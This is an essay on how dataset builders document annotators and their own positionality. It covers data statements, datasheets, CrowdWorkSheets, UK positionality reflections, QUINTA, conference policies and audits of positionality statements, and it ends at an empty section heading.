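Annotators can't change most of a dataset's design, so several researchers have written questions for dataset builders. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposes that builders publish a structured description of every language dataset. In it, they say why they chose the texts, which language variety the texts are in, who wrote or spoke them, and under what circumstances. They also give the age, gender, ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training of the annotators and the people who developed the guidelines.

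Bender and Friedman want builders to write the statement while they make the dataset, so that it can influence which texts they collect. They wrote their own two examples afterwards, in conversation with the people who had made the datasets. One example covers the tweets that Zeerak Waseem used to compare activists with crowd workers. The tweets were in English, but 15 of the 16 activists were native speakers of Danish and only one of English. The crowd workers' native languages were unknown. Language may have contributed to the difference between the two groups, along with politics and knowledge.

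The statement also records that about 23% of the tweets were reactions to one Australian television show, *My Kitchen Rules*. A user who wants a general sample of online sexism needs to know this. If the builders had noticed the problem during collection, they could have searched for different tweets instead of only warning users afterwards.

Some builders have since published this kind of information. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), which describes a German hate-speech dataset, reports that six of its seven annotators were under 30 and that the lead author served as the expert annotator. For *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), a collection of aggressive social-media posts in several languages, the builders could identify the writers only by language. They guessed that many were Indian or Bangladeshi but said they had no data to support this.

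Many dataset builders still report little or nothing about their annotators. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) examined 29 papers about benchmarks (standard tests for models) that used human annotators. Seventeen gave no demographic information, and none gave the annotators' age, gender or ethnicity. Some of these papers predate the proposal for data statements, so their builders had not necessarily chosen to omit one. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman describe their work to encourage wider use of data statements in *Data Statements from Technical Concept to Community Practice*.

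Bender and Friedman also imagined how strictly requiring data statements could backfire. In their scenario, a professional association makes them compulsory, and conferences then reject papers from regions whose researchers are less familiar with the format. Other researchers stop making new datasets because it is easier to reuse an old one and copy its statement.

Also in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets of any kind. In a datasheet, the builders explain why they made the dataset, who funded it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled the data, which uses suit it and who will maintain it. They can answer questions about purpose before collection begins and add the rest as they work. A datasheet covers more of a dataset's life than a data statement but requires less detail about speakers and annotators.

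### Twenty-five questions about crowd work

Denton and colleagues recommend that dataset builders who use crowd workers consider, before labelling starts, whether people from different backgrounds might judge the items differently, and what could go wrong if none of the workers has relevant experience. They also recommend that builders decide whether to publish only the majority label for each item.

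In 2022, the same researchers and two colleagues turned these recommendations into *CrowdWorkSheets*, a set of 25 questions. Dataset builders answer them in five stages, covering the task, the choice of annotators, the platform and pay, the analysis of the labels, and the release of the dataset. For example, they state what they assume about annotators, whether some perspectives should count more than others, and whether annotators can later withdraw their labels.

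Dataset builders need to take care when deciding whose perspective should count more, because expertise can mislead. *CrowdWorkSheets* cites research in which annotators judged whether a text stated a medical relationship, such as one between a drug and a disease. Medical experts were more likely than other people to say that a text stated a relationship when it didn't, because they already knew the relationship was real. Careful readers without medical training may therefore be better than doctors at labelling what a text says.

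The researchers show how to answer the questions with a hypothetical dataset of 20,000 tweets. Its builders recruit people who have experienced online harassment and pay them at least $25 an hour. To protect the annotators' privacy, the builders keep no record of who gave which label, so annotators can't withdraw their labels later. A real team that answered the questions early could still choose between privacy and the option to withdraw labels, or keep the records for a limited period. But because the example is hypothetical, it can't show whether teams with a deadline would do this.

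### The positionality reflection in UK guidance

British public-sector teams can use a similar exercise, called a "positionality reflection", for any AI project. It appears in *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024), a workbook in the series *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* by Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2024). The series follows official guidance on AI ethics and safety that the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, worked with two government bodies to publish in 2019.

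Each team member first considers four parts of their position: personal characteristics, education and work, the institution and team, and socioeconomic history. The team then answers five questions together:

- How do our positions relate to those of the people whom the project affects?
- How could our positions influence our view of its benefits and harms?
- How could they limit that view?
- How could they strengthen it?
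- Whose missing viewpoints would improve our assessment?

The team does this while planning the project and again each time it later assesses the project's impact. The answers help determine how much say affected people get, which can range from receiving information to making decisions. A team that finds a gap in its knowledge then has to decide whom to involve.

In the workbook's practice case, a council wants a model to identify land for housing. The model would speed up building, but the new process would remove a consultation with neighbours. If nobody on the team lives near the kind of land the model might select, the team has a reason to let residents help decide what "suitable" means. According to the workbook, consultation can become cosmetic, and teams may lack the time or money for the level of involvement they think is right.

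The institute's online course adds questions about power. In *Reflect on Purpose, Positionality and Power*, teams compare their own interest in collecting data with the interests of the people it affects. For example, a council may want labels that reduce its repair costs, while tenants want labels that get repairs done.

Evidence that teams use the positionality reflection is mostly indirect. The institute wrote *Process Based Governance in Action* (2024) to help the Department for Business and Trade adopt its framework. David Leslie, who leads this work at the institute, described the 2019 guidance as widely used, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute produces public sector tools for ethical AI*. This is his own assessment, and a team could use the guidance without doing the reflection. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Power and Positionality in AI* (2025) is a 30-to-40-minute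 staff training activity for people who work with data, and it refers to a UNESCO assessment tool with a similar reflection. None of these sources shows how often teams changed a project as a result of reflecting on their positionality.

### QUINTA and the researcher's own decisions

In *QUINTA*, Alicia Boyd proposes that researchers ask who is included in the data, how their methods might increase inequality, and what their own position is in relation to the data. They repeat these three questions in each of six phases: design, collection, cleaning, exploration, modelling and interpretation. A researcher can work through the questions alone or with her team, without involving the community she is studying.

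Boyd applies the questions to her own earlier research on the #metoo movement. Many people date the movement to a tweet by the actor Alyssa Milano in 2017, but the activist Tarana Burke had begun using "me too" in 2006 to support women of colour who had survived sexual violence. Boyd collected tweets by starting from both women and tracing the accounts that people mentioned.

Boyd then mapped which hashtags occurred together. Analysts often simplify such a map by deleting the hashtags with the fewest connections, but this removes small communities. She instead deleted the largest hashtag, #metoo, which made tags such as #metooqueer and #metoodisabled easier to see. Her choice of what to delete affected which survivors appeared in the results.

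Other answers did not change the dataset. Boyd had removed tweets that were not in English, and the questions about cleaning led her to say that this silenced East Asian and Spanish-speaking users in particular. She left the tweets out but reported the exclusion as a limitation, which is useful for readers to know.

Boyd, who devised QUINTA, demonstrated it on a project that already aimed to find marginalised communities, so the demonstration doesn't show that its questions would lead another researcher to the same choices. She warns that QUINTA could become a "fig leaf" if people use it without serious effort, and notes that reflexivity can take too long or turn into self-absorbed confession.

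### An invented example: sorting repair requests

Suppose a city council wants a model to sort tenants' repair requests into "urgent" and "routine". Four employees collect 8,000 messages from an online form and plan to have three annotators label each one. All four own their homes and speak English as their first language. They decide to answer one question from each of four tools before labelling begins.

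| Question | The team's answer | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Whose viewpoint is missing? (UK guidance) | Nobody on the team has rented from the council | Discuss the categories with tenants |
| Who wrote the texts? (data statement) | People who use the online form, while many older tenants telephone | Add transcripts of calls |
| Whose perspectives should count more? (*CrowdWorkSheets*) | Electricians know which faults are dangerous, and tenants know what it is like to live with them | Recruit both and store their labels separately |
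| Whom does the cleaning silence? (*QUINTA*) | The writers of 600 messages in other languages | Translate the messages instead of deleting them |

One tenant has written, "Sorry to bother you, there's some black on the bedroom wall again." The employees see a stain and would label the message routine. Another tenant, who has lived with mould, notices the word "again", which suggests that an earlier repair failed, and wants to know whether a child sleeps in the room. Because the team can't tell from the message, it adds a third category, "call the tenant", which more labelling under the original two categories could not have produced.

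The team could also use reflexive annotating. At £2.40 per reflection, collecting reflections for all 24,000 labels would cost £57,600. Collecting them only for the 1,200 labels on the 400 messages that divide annotators most would cost £2,880. If an annotator explains that her son developed asthma in a damp flat, the team learns what kind of experience to look for when it recruits more people. But she has also revealed her son's medical history, so the team should let annotators skip the explanation and keep all explanations out of the published file.

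When a team asks who is missing from its data also matters. If the council deletes recordings of telephone calls after 90 days, a team that asks in the first week can still save the recordings, but one that waits until it fills in its data statement at the end of the year can only report that the dataset leaves out tenants who telephoned.

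## What positionality statements say, who asks for them and what audits found

A positionality statement is a passage in which researchers tell readers how their background bears on the research. ACM FAccT (2026), the main conference on fairness in computing, describes it to authors as a short summary of how their background and experiences "inform or shape the work". A team can also examine its position throughout a project without publishing a statement.

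Some authors give their race, gender, class or nationality, and others describe their training, employer, political beliefs or ties to the people they studied. They can do this individually or as a group. The University of Michigan's *Positionality Statements in Brief* includes an example in which one unnamed author identifies as Black and white and four others as white. Authors who would rather not be specific can write only that they have lived experience of the subject.

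Many statements appear in the methods section, near the description of data collection. Software engineers have sometimes put a sentence about themselves under "threats to validity", the section on what could have made their results wrong. FAccT tells authors to put the statement at the end of the paper, with the acknowledgements, and to discuss the limitations of their methods in the main text. Authors who follow this rule may never connect their description of themselves to the decisions they made.

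Readers learn much more from a positionality statement that connects the builders' backgrounds to how they made the dataset. If the builders write "none of us reads Punjabi, so we relied on one translator to write the guidelines", a reader knows which part of the dataset to check and why. A statement such as "we are three white engineers from Canada" leaves the reader to guess how any of that affected the labels.

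In *Positionality practices and dimensions of impact on equity research*, engineering education researchers reflected on their own work and found that their positions had affected six parts of it: the topic, their view of what exists, their view of what counts as knowledge, their methods, their relations with participants and how they communicated. In a dataset project, these would correspond roughly to the task, the categories, the test of a correct label, the recruitment and aggregation, the treatment of annotators and the documentation. Dataset builders who are unsure what to write in a positionality statement could go through these one at a time.

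### Two published statements

Miceli and Posada, who studied data workers in Venezuela and Argentina, put their statement in the methods section. Both are multiracial, cisgender and the first academics in their families, and one identifies as female and the other as male. They were born in different Latin American countries, speak Spanish as their first language, trained in sociology and communication, and live as immigrants in the Global North. They grew up in working-class families in the same regions as the workers, but acknowledge that their experience of class differs from the workers' and that their jobs give them privileges the workers lack. They say they made a great effort to stay reflexive.

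This tells readers a fair amount about the researchers' relationship to the workers, but not what they did differently as a result. Readers can infer some of that from the next few pages, where the researchers explain that they interviewed the workers and analysed the transcripts in Spanish, and translated quotations only afterwards. Two researchers who spoke only English would have needed interpreters and might have missed things.

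To get into the Argentine firm, the researcher on site had to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covered the clients' identities and details of their models. The agreement was part of the researchers' position, because it determined what they could tell readers about the most powerful people in the process. It probably limits the study more than either author's gender does, but it appears in the description of the fieldwork and not in the positionality statement.

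In *The Human Labour of Data Work*, Hall, Dalal and colleagues (2025) describe how they built World Wide Dishes, a dataset of 765 dishes from 106 countries. Volunteers supplied the names, ingredients, customs and some of the photographs. "Community ambassadors" recruited volunteers in their own regions and helped them take part. All ten people on the original team were also ambassadors.

Their statement has two parts, headed "Who are the authors?" and "How does who we are impact what we did?" For the first part, they tabulated the ten members' training, institutions, work with African machine-learning groups, months on the project and the country each represented. The table leaves out race, gender and class. An eleventh author, who was not on the team that made the dataset, joined later for her knowledge of ethnographic methods.

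In the second part, they write that volunteers saw them as technical experts. They used this authority to show people how badly existing systems represented local food, which they think encouraged people to contribute. Belonging to the same communities probably helped them gain the volunteers' trust, and it meant they knew which devices and ways of communicating people used. They also say their analysis concentrates on emotional and social labour because this labour had weighed on them.

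Readers can check several of these effects against the rest of the paper. While testing the website, ambassadors noticed that volunteers might not understand the university's consent form even in their own language, partly because of terms such as "cookies". The team then wrote a short version with the ambassadors and linked to the full form. Ambassadors also warned that many volunteers would have slow mobile connections, so the team designed the site for phones, and 62% of the volunteers used mobile devices.

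Hall and colleagues say that their connections helped them recruit volunteers, but they leave users to infer that the dataset probably covers best the places where the team knew people. Seven of the top ten countries on the project's leaderboard, which ranked countries by number of dishes, had an ambassador on the original team. Nigeria came first with 103 dishes. Users would also want to know that a single volunteer supplied all 33 dishes listed for the Philippines, so that list depends on one person's memory.

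Hall and colleagues' statement is still more useful than the other for judging the data, because it links positions to decisions. It was also easier to write, since their whole paper is about how the team worked and they had collected written and recorded reflections from nine members. The builders of an ordinary dataset may have only half a page for a statement and no collected reflections to draw on.

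### Rewriting a list of identities

Suppose three researchers make a dataset of 5,000 comments on football videos, labelled "banter" or "abuse". In their paper they write: "The authors are two men and one woman. Two are white British and one is British Nigerian. All are heterosexual, speak English as their first language and have degrees in computer science. Two support the same football club. One works for a company that sells moderation software."

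All of this may be true, but a user of the dataset can do almost nothing with it. The table below links each item to a decision, using invented details.

| On the list | What the authors could write instead |
|---|---|
| Two men and one woman | We first collected comments only on men's matches, because those are the ones two of us watch. The third author objected, and we added 1,200 comments on women's matches. |
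| Two white British, one British Nigerian | Our first definition of abuse covered only words. One of us had seen friends receive monkey emojis, so we added emojis. |
| All heterosexual | None of us thought to check how annotators read homophobic chants. Test this before relying on the labels. |
| English as a first language | We could not read 600 of the comments and chose not to pay for translation, so we left them out. |
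| Degrees in computer science | We took a majority vote out of habit. We have published the individual votes for anyone who wants to combine them differently. |
| Two support the same club | We may excuse our own club's chants. Supporters of four rival clubs checked the 300 comments that mention it. |
| One works for a moderation company | The company paid the annotators and wanted two labels, because its software either deletes a comment or leaves it up. We would have added "unclear". |

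The new version is several times longer than the list but doesn't mention anyone's race, gender or sexuality, because readers need to know what the authors noticed or missed and can usually learn that without knowing who they are. The list was still worth making within the team, because without it the three might not have realised that nobody had thought about homophobic chants.

A user can check much of the new version by counting the comments on women's matches and downloading the individual votes, but she can't check whether the authors are right about the causes. Another supporter, of any background, might have known about the emojis, and the authors may have kept only two labels partly because it was less work. People don't always know why they made a decision, so even a detailed statement is the authors' own account of what influenced them.

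The company's role also belongs under competing interests, because the company paid. But a reader who finds it only there won't learn that what the company sells is the reason the labels don't include "unclear".

### What conferences ask authors to write

Large machine-learning conferences first asked authors about the consequences of their work. *AI Ethics Statements* recounts that NeurIPS required a broader impact statement in every paper in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist in 2021.

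Conferences on responsible AI had inspired such rules without adopting them for their own authors. Olteanu, Ekstrand and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too*, thought this inconsistent, because well-meant research on fairness can also do harm. They proposed that papers on responsible AI include four kinds of reflection, which authors had often run together:

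- a positionality statement, on how the authors' training, experience and goals might affect their approach
- an ethical considerations statement, on the ethical problems they met during the work and how they dealt with them
- a discussion of limitations, on the weaknesses of their data and methods
- an adverse impact statement, on the harm the work might do once other people use it

They illustrate the difference between ethical considerations and adverse impact with research in which crowd workers label harmful content. The risk to those workers is an ethical concern during the research. After the paper is published, other teams may copy the method and expose more workers to such content, which is an adverse impact. A positionality statement for the same paper might explain why the researchers thought of using crowd workers, for instance because everyone in their field does.

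Olteanu and colleagues say that a positionality statement need not reveal demographics or other sensitive information. Authors can include whatever helps readers understand their perspective. Authors who believe their worldview made no difference can say so, since Olteanu and colleagues consider that belief a position too. They also warn that mentioning an unusual characteristic could identify an author during anonymous review.

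They end with their own statement, which they call an imperfect example. It covers the four authors' research and professional concerns but not their race or nationality. One has studied how unstated values influence research, and another the well-being of workers, which explains quite well why they wanted other researchers to write about values and labour. Two of the four worked at Microsoft Research, as listed under the title, but in the statement they don't discuss whether a technology company's employees might see responsible AI differently from other people.

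The following year, FAccT's program chairs recommended that authors include positionality statements with their submissions. *Disclosure without Engagement* (Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas, 2025) reports that the number of statements then rose dramatically.

ACM FAccT later became less insistent on the statement. For the 2026 conference, it made the statement optional and told authors to leave it out of the version for reviewers. In the 2027 guide's entry on positionality statements, it asks authors to leave the statement out only if it might identify them. But elsewhere in the guide, it still lists the statement among the sections to omit. ACM FAccT also warns that it may reject without review any paper that breaks the anonymity rules, so cautious authors will probably add the statement after the paper is accepted.

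Adding the statement only in the final version protects anonymity, but it means that many reviewers never see the statement and can't ask the authors to explain it. A reviewer who reads "we recruited annotators from one university" in the submission can ask what difference that made.

Unlike the 2026 guide, the 2027 guide also refers authors to the positionality reflection in the UK's guidance on AI ethics. Teams do that exercise while planning a project, so an author who first learns of it when formatting a finished paper can use it only to improve the positionality statement.

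FAccT has stricter rules about generative AI. Every author must say whether they used it in preparing the paper and, if so, which tool and for what. The statement goes into the anonymous submission, and FAccT can reject a paper without review if its authors don't disclose that they used generative AI. This kind of rule is easier to enforce because using a chatbot to correct grammar is a definite act, whereas nobody can list everything in their life that influenced a paper.

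ACM RESPECT, a conference on equity in computing, requires positionality statements. Medina-Kim's *RESPECT AI Statement* explains in passing that the conference does so because all knowledge is socially situated. This is Harding's first claim, and it applies to papers on any subject. But RESPECT papers are about equity and marginalised communities, where it is easier to see what a researcher's position could change.

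General machine-learning conferences have asked for other things. The requirements that Olteanu and colleagues found in 2023 concerned risks, ethics and limitations:

| Conference | What it asked of authors in 2023 |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A detailed checklist |
| ICML | An explanation of any risks from the methods, application or data, and of possible remedies |
| ICLR | An ethics statement (encouraged) |
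| ACL venues | Sections on limitations and on ethical and broader impact (encouraged), and a checklist for responsible research |
| EMNLP | A discussion of limitations (compulsory) and a statement of broader impact (optional) |

An author could have met all of these without describing her own background. Some authors might have disclosed part of their position anyway, by reporting as a limitation that they labelled the data themselves.

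NeurIPS has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021. According to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), NeurIPS encouraged authors to use datasheets or data statements, and required a public link and a clear licence. In 2023 the organisers added a rule that authors disclose any use of language models, and kept it in 2024. Data statements, as Bender and Friedman designed them, describe the people who wrote the labelling guidelines, so the track indirectly encouraged some disclosure of position. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* concludes that the policies still mostly produced descriptive information about datasets. A licence, for example, does not explain why a form offered two options for gender.

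### What audits of published statements found

Schroeder and colleagues analysed every positionality statement at FAccT from 2018 to 2024. They recorded which aspects of identity authors disclosed and how far those authors explored the possible effects on their research. They found some thoughtful statements, but many disclosed identities without discussing how these affected the research.

They worry that such statements invite stereotyping. If readers learn only that an author is a Muslim woman, they have to rely on their assumptions about what Muslim women think to guess how her identity affected a dataset of online abuse. She may have contributed the statistical analysis and had no part in defining abuse.

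Schroeder and colleagues also found a notable lack of reflection on industry affiliation. The omission is odd at a conference about the effects of computing systems, since an employer can decide what its researchers study, which data they see and, as Scheuerman found, what they publish. Authors may think that naming a company under the title is enough, or they may find it easier to write about their gender than about their employer.

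A third problem was that some authors used identity to excuse choices of method. In an invented example, a team writes, "As researchers based in the United States, we recruited American annotators." The team could have recruited workers in many other countries through online platforms, but may have wanted to save money or avoid translating the guidelines. If they said so, a reader could ask whether the saving was worth it. The team behind the football dataset would have made the same mistake if they had written that they left out 600 comments because the researchers were English speakers, when the reason was that they didn't pay for translation.

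Like the content analysis of computer-vision papers, an audit of statements can't show what authors discussed but left out, such as worries about an employer. The 2024 surge also included authors who were probably writing their first statement, at a conference's request and perhaps near a deadline. Schroeder and colleagues suggest giving more support to researchers whose fields have no tradition of reflexivity, and testing whether efforts to encourage reflexivity work.

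The results from human-computer interaction are similar, though researchers there have discussed reflexivity for longer. Singh, Dechant and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Positionality in HCI*, reviewed statements from 11 years of papers at CHI, a leading conference in the field, and surveyed 75 researchers. They found that people often see the statements as a box-ticking exercise and that authors seldom discuss how their position influenced the research. Statements were often confined to more sensitive subjects. A CHI author who studies typing speed may therefore not feel obliged to describe himself, as one who studies refugees might, even though he also chose which people to study.

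The survey is weaker evidence about researchers in general than the review is about papers, because people with strong opinions about positionality statements are more likely to answer questions about them. But the FAccT and CHI audits used different papers and reached much the same conclusion about missing effects, so the problem is probably not limited to one conference.

Counts from narrower fields suggest that positionality statements have often been uncommon even where one would most expect them. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) found that a minority of papers on that subject reported the researchers' positionality, often by saying that they belonged to a marginalised group themselves. *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (de Sousa, de Souza Santos and Gama, 2024) gives the proportion as 23% of 88 papers, or about 20. Most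 papers did not discuss how the researchers' positions might have affected the work. The privacy review suggests that beliefs and academic training may sometimes be more relevant than identity.

De Sousa and colleagues looked for statements in 131 papers on diversity in software engineering, published up to May 2020. They searched for four terms:

| Term | Papers containing it |
|---|---|
| "reflexivity" | 0 |
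| "positionality" | 0 |
| "position statement" | 2 |
| "bias" | 85 |

One of the two papers containing the phrase "position statement" only cited another work with those words in its title. The other had a "Position Statement" subsection, in which the researchers said that their team included Black women who wanted to disrupt the dominant norms in computing, and that they had more than 18 years of research experience on the subject. They did not discuss how their closeness to the subject might have biased them.

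Reading the papers that mentioned "bias" turned up four more with relevant passages. The first shared an author with the paper just described and contained a "statement of standpoint". The team said they had guarded against their own assumptions by keeping all the variation between their interviews with Black women, including experiences unlike their own. This is a short but complete example of an explained effect, because it gives the position, the risk and the team's response. The second team, writing on gender and performance, noted that two women and two men had evaluated the answers. The third mentioned that both workshop leaders were women, and the fourth discussed the need to question the researchers' own approach.

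The field therefore had some explicit statements, but only in five of 131 papers, or under 4%. The search could have missed others in the 44 papers that contained none of the four terms, where a sentence such as "we are both former testers" would have gone unnoticed. However, these papers were all about diversity, and researchers who compare programming languages probably write about themselves even less.

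De Sousa and colleagues also wrote to the 131 papers' authors at 285 working addresses and received 21 replies, a response rate of about 7%. Some respondents said they described their position in the methods section. Others treated having co-authors of different genders and backgrounds as a substitute for a statement. A mixed team may well catch more mistakes, but readers can't tell from the author list whether the members disagreed or whose view prevailed. One respondent said anonymous review made statements difficult, a problem FAccT has tried to address in its rules.

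These percentages can't show whether statements have become more common. The 4% comes from software engineering research from before mid-2020 and the 23% from privacy research that includes later work, and the two groups of reviewers looked for statements in different ways. The clearest evidence of change is the increase at FAccT, which followed a request from the organisers.

### Statements in dataset papers

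FAccT and CHI publish all kinds of research, including interviews, legal arguments and experiments. The audits of positionality statements at these conferences describe each conference's authors as a whole, so a dataset user can't learn from them how often dataset builders write statements or what those statements contain.

The closest thing to a separate count comes from *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS* (Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues, 2024), which assessed the documentation of 60 datasets from the NeurIPS datasets track, published from 2021 to 2023, on 18 points. One point was "context awareness", meaning an understanding that data come from a particular situation and are not neutral. Bhardwaj and colleagues' criteria for it, set out on a conference poster, include a positionality statement and a reflexive approach, such as a discussion of how a field's ideas about knowledge affect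 its assumptions and methods.

The auditors found that documentation was rarely context-aware and did not improve over the three years. Dataset builders did better at documenting matters close to building models. In the final round, the best-documented dataset met 86% of the minimum requirements and the worst met 39%. So some builders documented a great deal but said little about the context their data came from.

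In the final round of the assessment, two reviewers scored each of 30 randomly chosen datasets, and their scores agreed closely. Some of that agreement may be because they could discuss their differences and change their scores. The sample was also small, given that the track accepted 322 papers in 2023 alone. The data end in 2023, so we can't tell from them whether dataset builders have written more about themselves since FAccT's recommendation.

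If dataset papers resemble the papers audited, more positionality statements would not necessarily tell users more. The most common failing the audits found was listing identities without saying how they affected the work. This is especially unhelpful in a dataset paper, because users want to know about particular labels. For example, a user of a hate speech dataset needs to know if nobody who wrote the categories could read the dialect used in half the comments, but may not care why the researchers became interested in hate speech.

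Another difficulty with dataset papers is that the authors may not be the people whose positions mattered most, and a review of authors' statements would miss this. A statement about the four named authors could be honest and detailed and still leave out the client, the outsourcing firm's managers and the annotators. World Wide Dishes largely avoided this by making ambassadors co-authors, which is harder to do with contractors whom a company is not allowed to contact.

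A thorough audit of dataset papers would record whether each has a positionality statement, whether the authors connect it to a decision, and whether it covers anyone besides them. The sample would need to be large. If 5% of dataset papers had statements (a made-up figure), a random sample of 200 would contain only about ten, too few to tell much about what dataset builders usually leave out. To find 50, auditors would have to read about 1,000 papers. Searching for "positionality" wouldn't be enough, since the most useful sentence may be one like "none of us could read the comments in Polish".

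## Arguments for and against positionality statements

The case for publishing positionality statements depends on four premises:

1. The authors' position affected the work in ways that the methods section doesn't show.
2. The authors can know how it did so and report it accurately.
3. Readers can use the report to judge the work better.
4. The benefit outweighs the cost to those who disclose.

In *Positionality and Its Problems*, Savolainen, Casey and colleagues (2023) reject positionality statements altogether. They argue that authors can't write credible ones, that science doesn't need them and that the statements undermine its impartiality. Other critics want more reflexivity but think published statements are a poor way to get it.

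### What a methods section leaves out

Pownall and Cordoba, writing for the higher-education website Wonkhe, argue that statements are relevant to quantitative as well as qualitative research because somebody chooses the questions, the data and the analysis, and decisions about samples and categories are never socially neutral. The face databases whose builders offered two genders are a plausible example, though the builders could have explained their categories in the methods section. A separate statement is necessary only for influences that an ordinary description of the method can't convey.

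In *Positionality statements in science*, Karhulahti (2024) treats an ethnographer as one of her study's instruments, whose details other scientists need to know. She writes down only a small part of what she sees and hears, so her field notes depend on what she noticed, and no account of her procedure can restore the rest. In another example, a researcher who isn't Korean codes medical interviews from South Korea. She may miss signals that would be obvious to a Korean colleague, but see other meanings more clearly because she is an outsider. A dataset builder who picks out examples of sarcasm in her second language is in much the same situation.

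Karhulahti recommends assessing how much each study depends on individual researchers' implicit decisions. A dataset builder who chose 500 jokes because they struck her as typical would have more to explain than one who drew them at random from a forum. Karhulahti thinks positionality statements suit some studies better than others and that journals shouldn't make them compulsory, whereas Pownall and Cordoba would like them to become an integral part of rigorous research.

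Savolainen and colleagues consider positionality statements unnecessary because science reduces bias collectively, through competition between researchers, whatever their biographies. In a 2023 opinion article for UnHerd, Savolainen wrote that there is nothing wrong with personal bias as long as researchers follow the rules, and that the important test is whether the best available data agree with their assumptions.

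This works well for claims that rivals can test against something none of them controls, such as the boiling point of a liquid. It works less well for a hate-speech dataset, because the builders' assumptions help produce the data. If their definition of hate covers only words, annotators will label a row of monkey emojis harmless, and a model that ignores emojis will score well on the test set because the test labels follow the same definition.

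Savolainen and colleagues recommend competition, and a rival could publish a better dataset, but she would have to notice the gap in the existing one first. They also insist on transparent methods, and a published definition would let her see the gap without knowing anything about the builders. So their objection limits the premise to judgments that the builders couldn't turn into a written rule.

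### How well authors can know their own position

Savolainen and colleagues argue that if a researcher's position distorts her work, it will also distort her positionality statement. In the UnHerd article, Savolainen adds that people, by definition, can't see their own blind spots.

Rose (1997) had raised a similar doubt from within feminist geography in *Situating knowledges*. She was interviewing a working-class Scottish man in an arts centre café when a friend of his walked past, and he joked that he was being interviewed for Radio 4, a national BBC station. Rose couldn't tell whether he meant the tape recorder, his own self-consciousness or her middle-class English accent. Later she wasn't sure whether he had said "Radio 4" or "Radio Forth", a regional commercial station. She didn't know what the joke revealed about their positions or how to write it into her research.

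Rose criticises "transparent reflexivity", her term for the attempt to fully understand oneself, the people one studies and the power relations around them. She thinks this raises questions too large for anyone to answer. A researcher who claimed to have answered them would come close to performing Haraway's god trick, and Rose calls this version the "goddess-trick". She also doubts that there is a fixed self to describe. Researchers form their sense of who they are partly through dealing with others, including the people they study, so their position can change while they are trying to report it.

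In *Moving beyond 'shopping list' positionality*, Folkes (2022) shows how easily a list of identities can leave out something important. She grew up working class in England and went to study social mobility in a working-class Welsh suburb. Residents could tell immediately from her accent that she wasn't Welsh. A statement written before the fieldwork might have mentioned her class but not her accent. Folkes wants researchers to discuss their position with participants as well as colleagues throughout a project.

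Rose and Savolainen have similar doubts about self-knowledge, but Savolainen would drop positionality statements, whereas Rose still wants researchers to show that their knowledge comes from a particular position, and suggests that they write the gaps and uncertainties into the research. For a dataset, this could mean a sentence such as "two annotators laughed at our definition of abuse, and we never found out why". Users would then know which definition to examine, even though the builders don't know what is wrong with it.

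Karhulahti replies to the sceptics by treating a stated position as an auxiliary hypothesis, an explicit assumption about how the researcher could affect the findings. Researchers will sometimes name a factor that had no effect and miss one that did. Readers can't verify what researchers say about their positions, but Karhulahti points out that readers can't be certain that researchers have reported all their data exclusions either. This comparison is slightly too favourable to positionality statements, because an auditor with access to the raw files might find an undisclosed exclusion but couldn't look up an influence the researcher failed to notice.

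Still, the argument from blind spots is weaker than it seems, because people can learn that they have them. A colour-blind electrician can learn from a test that he can't tell a red wire from a green one. Authors can likewise learn about their blind spots from annotators who object to a category or colleagues who read the same comments differently.

Authors can also test their guesses, instead of only reporting them in the finished paper, if they write them down early enough. Karhulahti recommends stating assumptions before the study, when researchers can still adjust it. For example, a team might write before labelling starts that none of its members follows cricket and that they expect their guidelines to misclassify cricket slang. They could then ask cricket fans to relabel 200 comments. If the fans change no more labels than a second group of ordinary annotators would, the team was wrong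 to worry.

*The Retreat to Positionality Statements* (2026), an article in *Theory & Psychology*, criticises the assumptions behind disclosing personal characteristics that might have influenced research. An author who lists her gender without saying how it affected the research leaves readers to assume that it did.

### What readers do with a disclosure

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on how readers of machine-learning papers respond to positionality statements. There is little evidence from other fields either. In *Reading up on the purpose, pros and cons of positionality statements*, Glessmer quotes Patricia Schwerdtle, one of Savolainen's co-authors, who found it amazing that the practice had spread so widely without evidence that it works. Pownall and Cordoba are now studying how and why researchers use positionality statements, particularly in quantitative research on higher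 education.

The most closely related experiments tested how the general public judges researchers who are personally affected by their topic. *When research is me-search* (Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer, 2021) reports two, with 621 participants in total. In the first, 314 people in Germany read the start of a proposal by a fictional Dr Lohr, who wanted to study how people react to queer employees at work. Half read that Dr Lohr identified as homosexual and was affected by the research, and the other half read that neither was true. The rest of the text was the same.

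Participants rated the affected researcher as more trustworthy (4.92 compared with 4.66 on a six-point scale), but they didn't rate that researcher's future findings as significantly more credible. Participants who already had warmer attitudes than average on LGBTQ issues trusted Dr Lohr clearly more when the topic affected Dr Lohr personally, while those with cooler attitudes showed no detectable difference in trust.

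Taking their two experiments together, Altenmüller and colleagues report that people with unfavourable attitudes to the topic (LGBTQ issues or veganism) trusted personally affected researchers less. The first experiment could hardly have shown this, because its participants were so sympathetic that even those one standard deviation below the average scored about 3.9 out of 6 on the attitude scale, above its midpoint. In the second experiment, participants also extended their opinion of the researcher to the whole field.

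These results count against the premise that readers judge research better when they know more about its authors. The proposal was equally good in both versions, but readers changed their opinion of its author according to whether they liked the topic. However, most participants were students, and they had no data or results to examine. Both versions mentioned Dr Lohr's sexuality, so the experiment can't show whether saying nothing would have been better. Dr Lohr also gave a reason for choosing the topic but didn't explain how being gay might affect the study.

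A useful experiment would measure both whether readers find mistakes in a dataset paper and how much they trust its authors. Researchers could plant a faulty category in a paper, then give one group a version with no positionality statement, a second group a version that lists the authors' identities, and a third group a version that explains how the authors' backgrounds affected the categories. If the third group found the fault more often, the statement would have helped. If all three groups found it equally often but their trust in the paper varied with the authors' race, the statement would have done harm.

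### Two identical datasets by different authors

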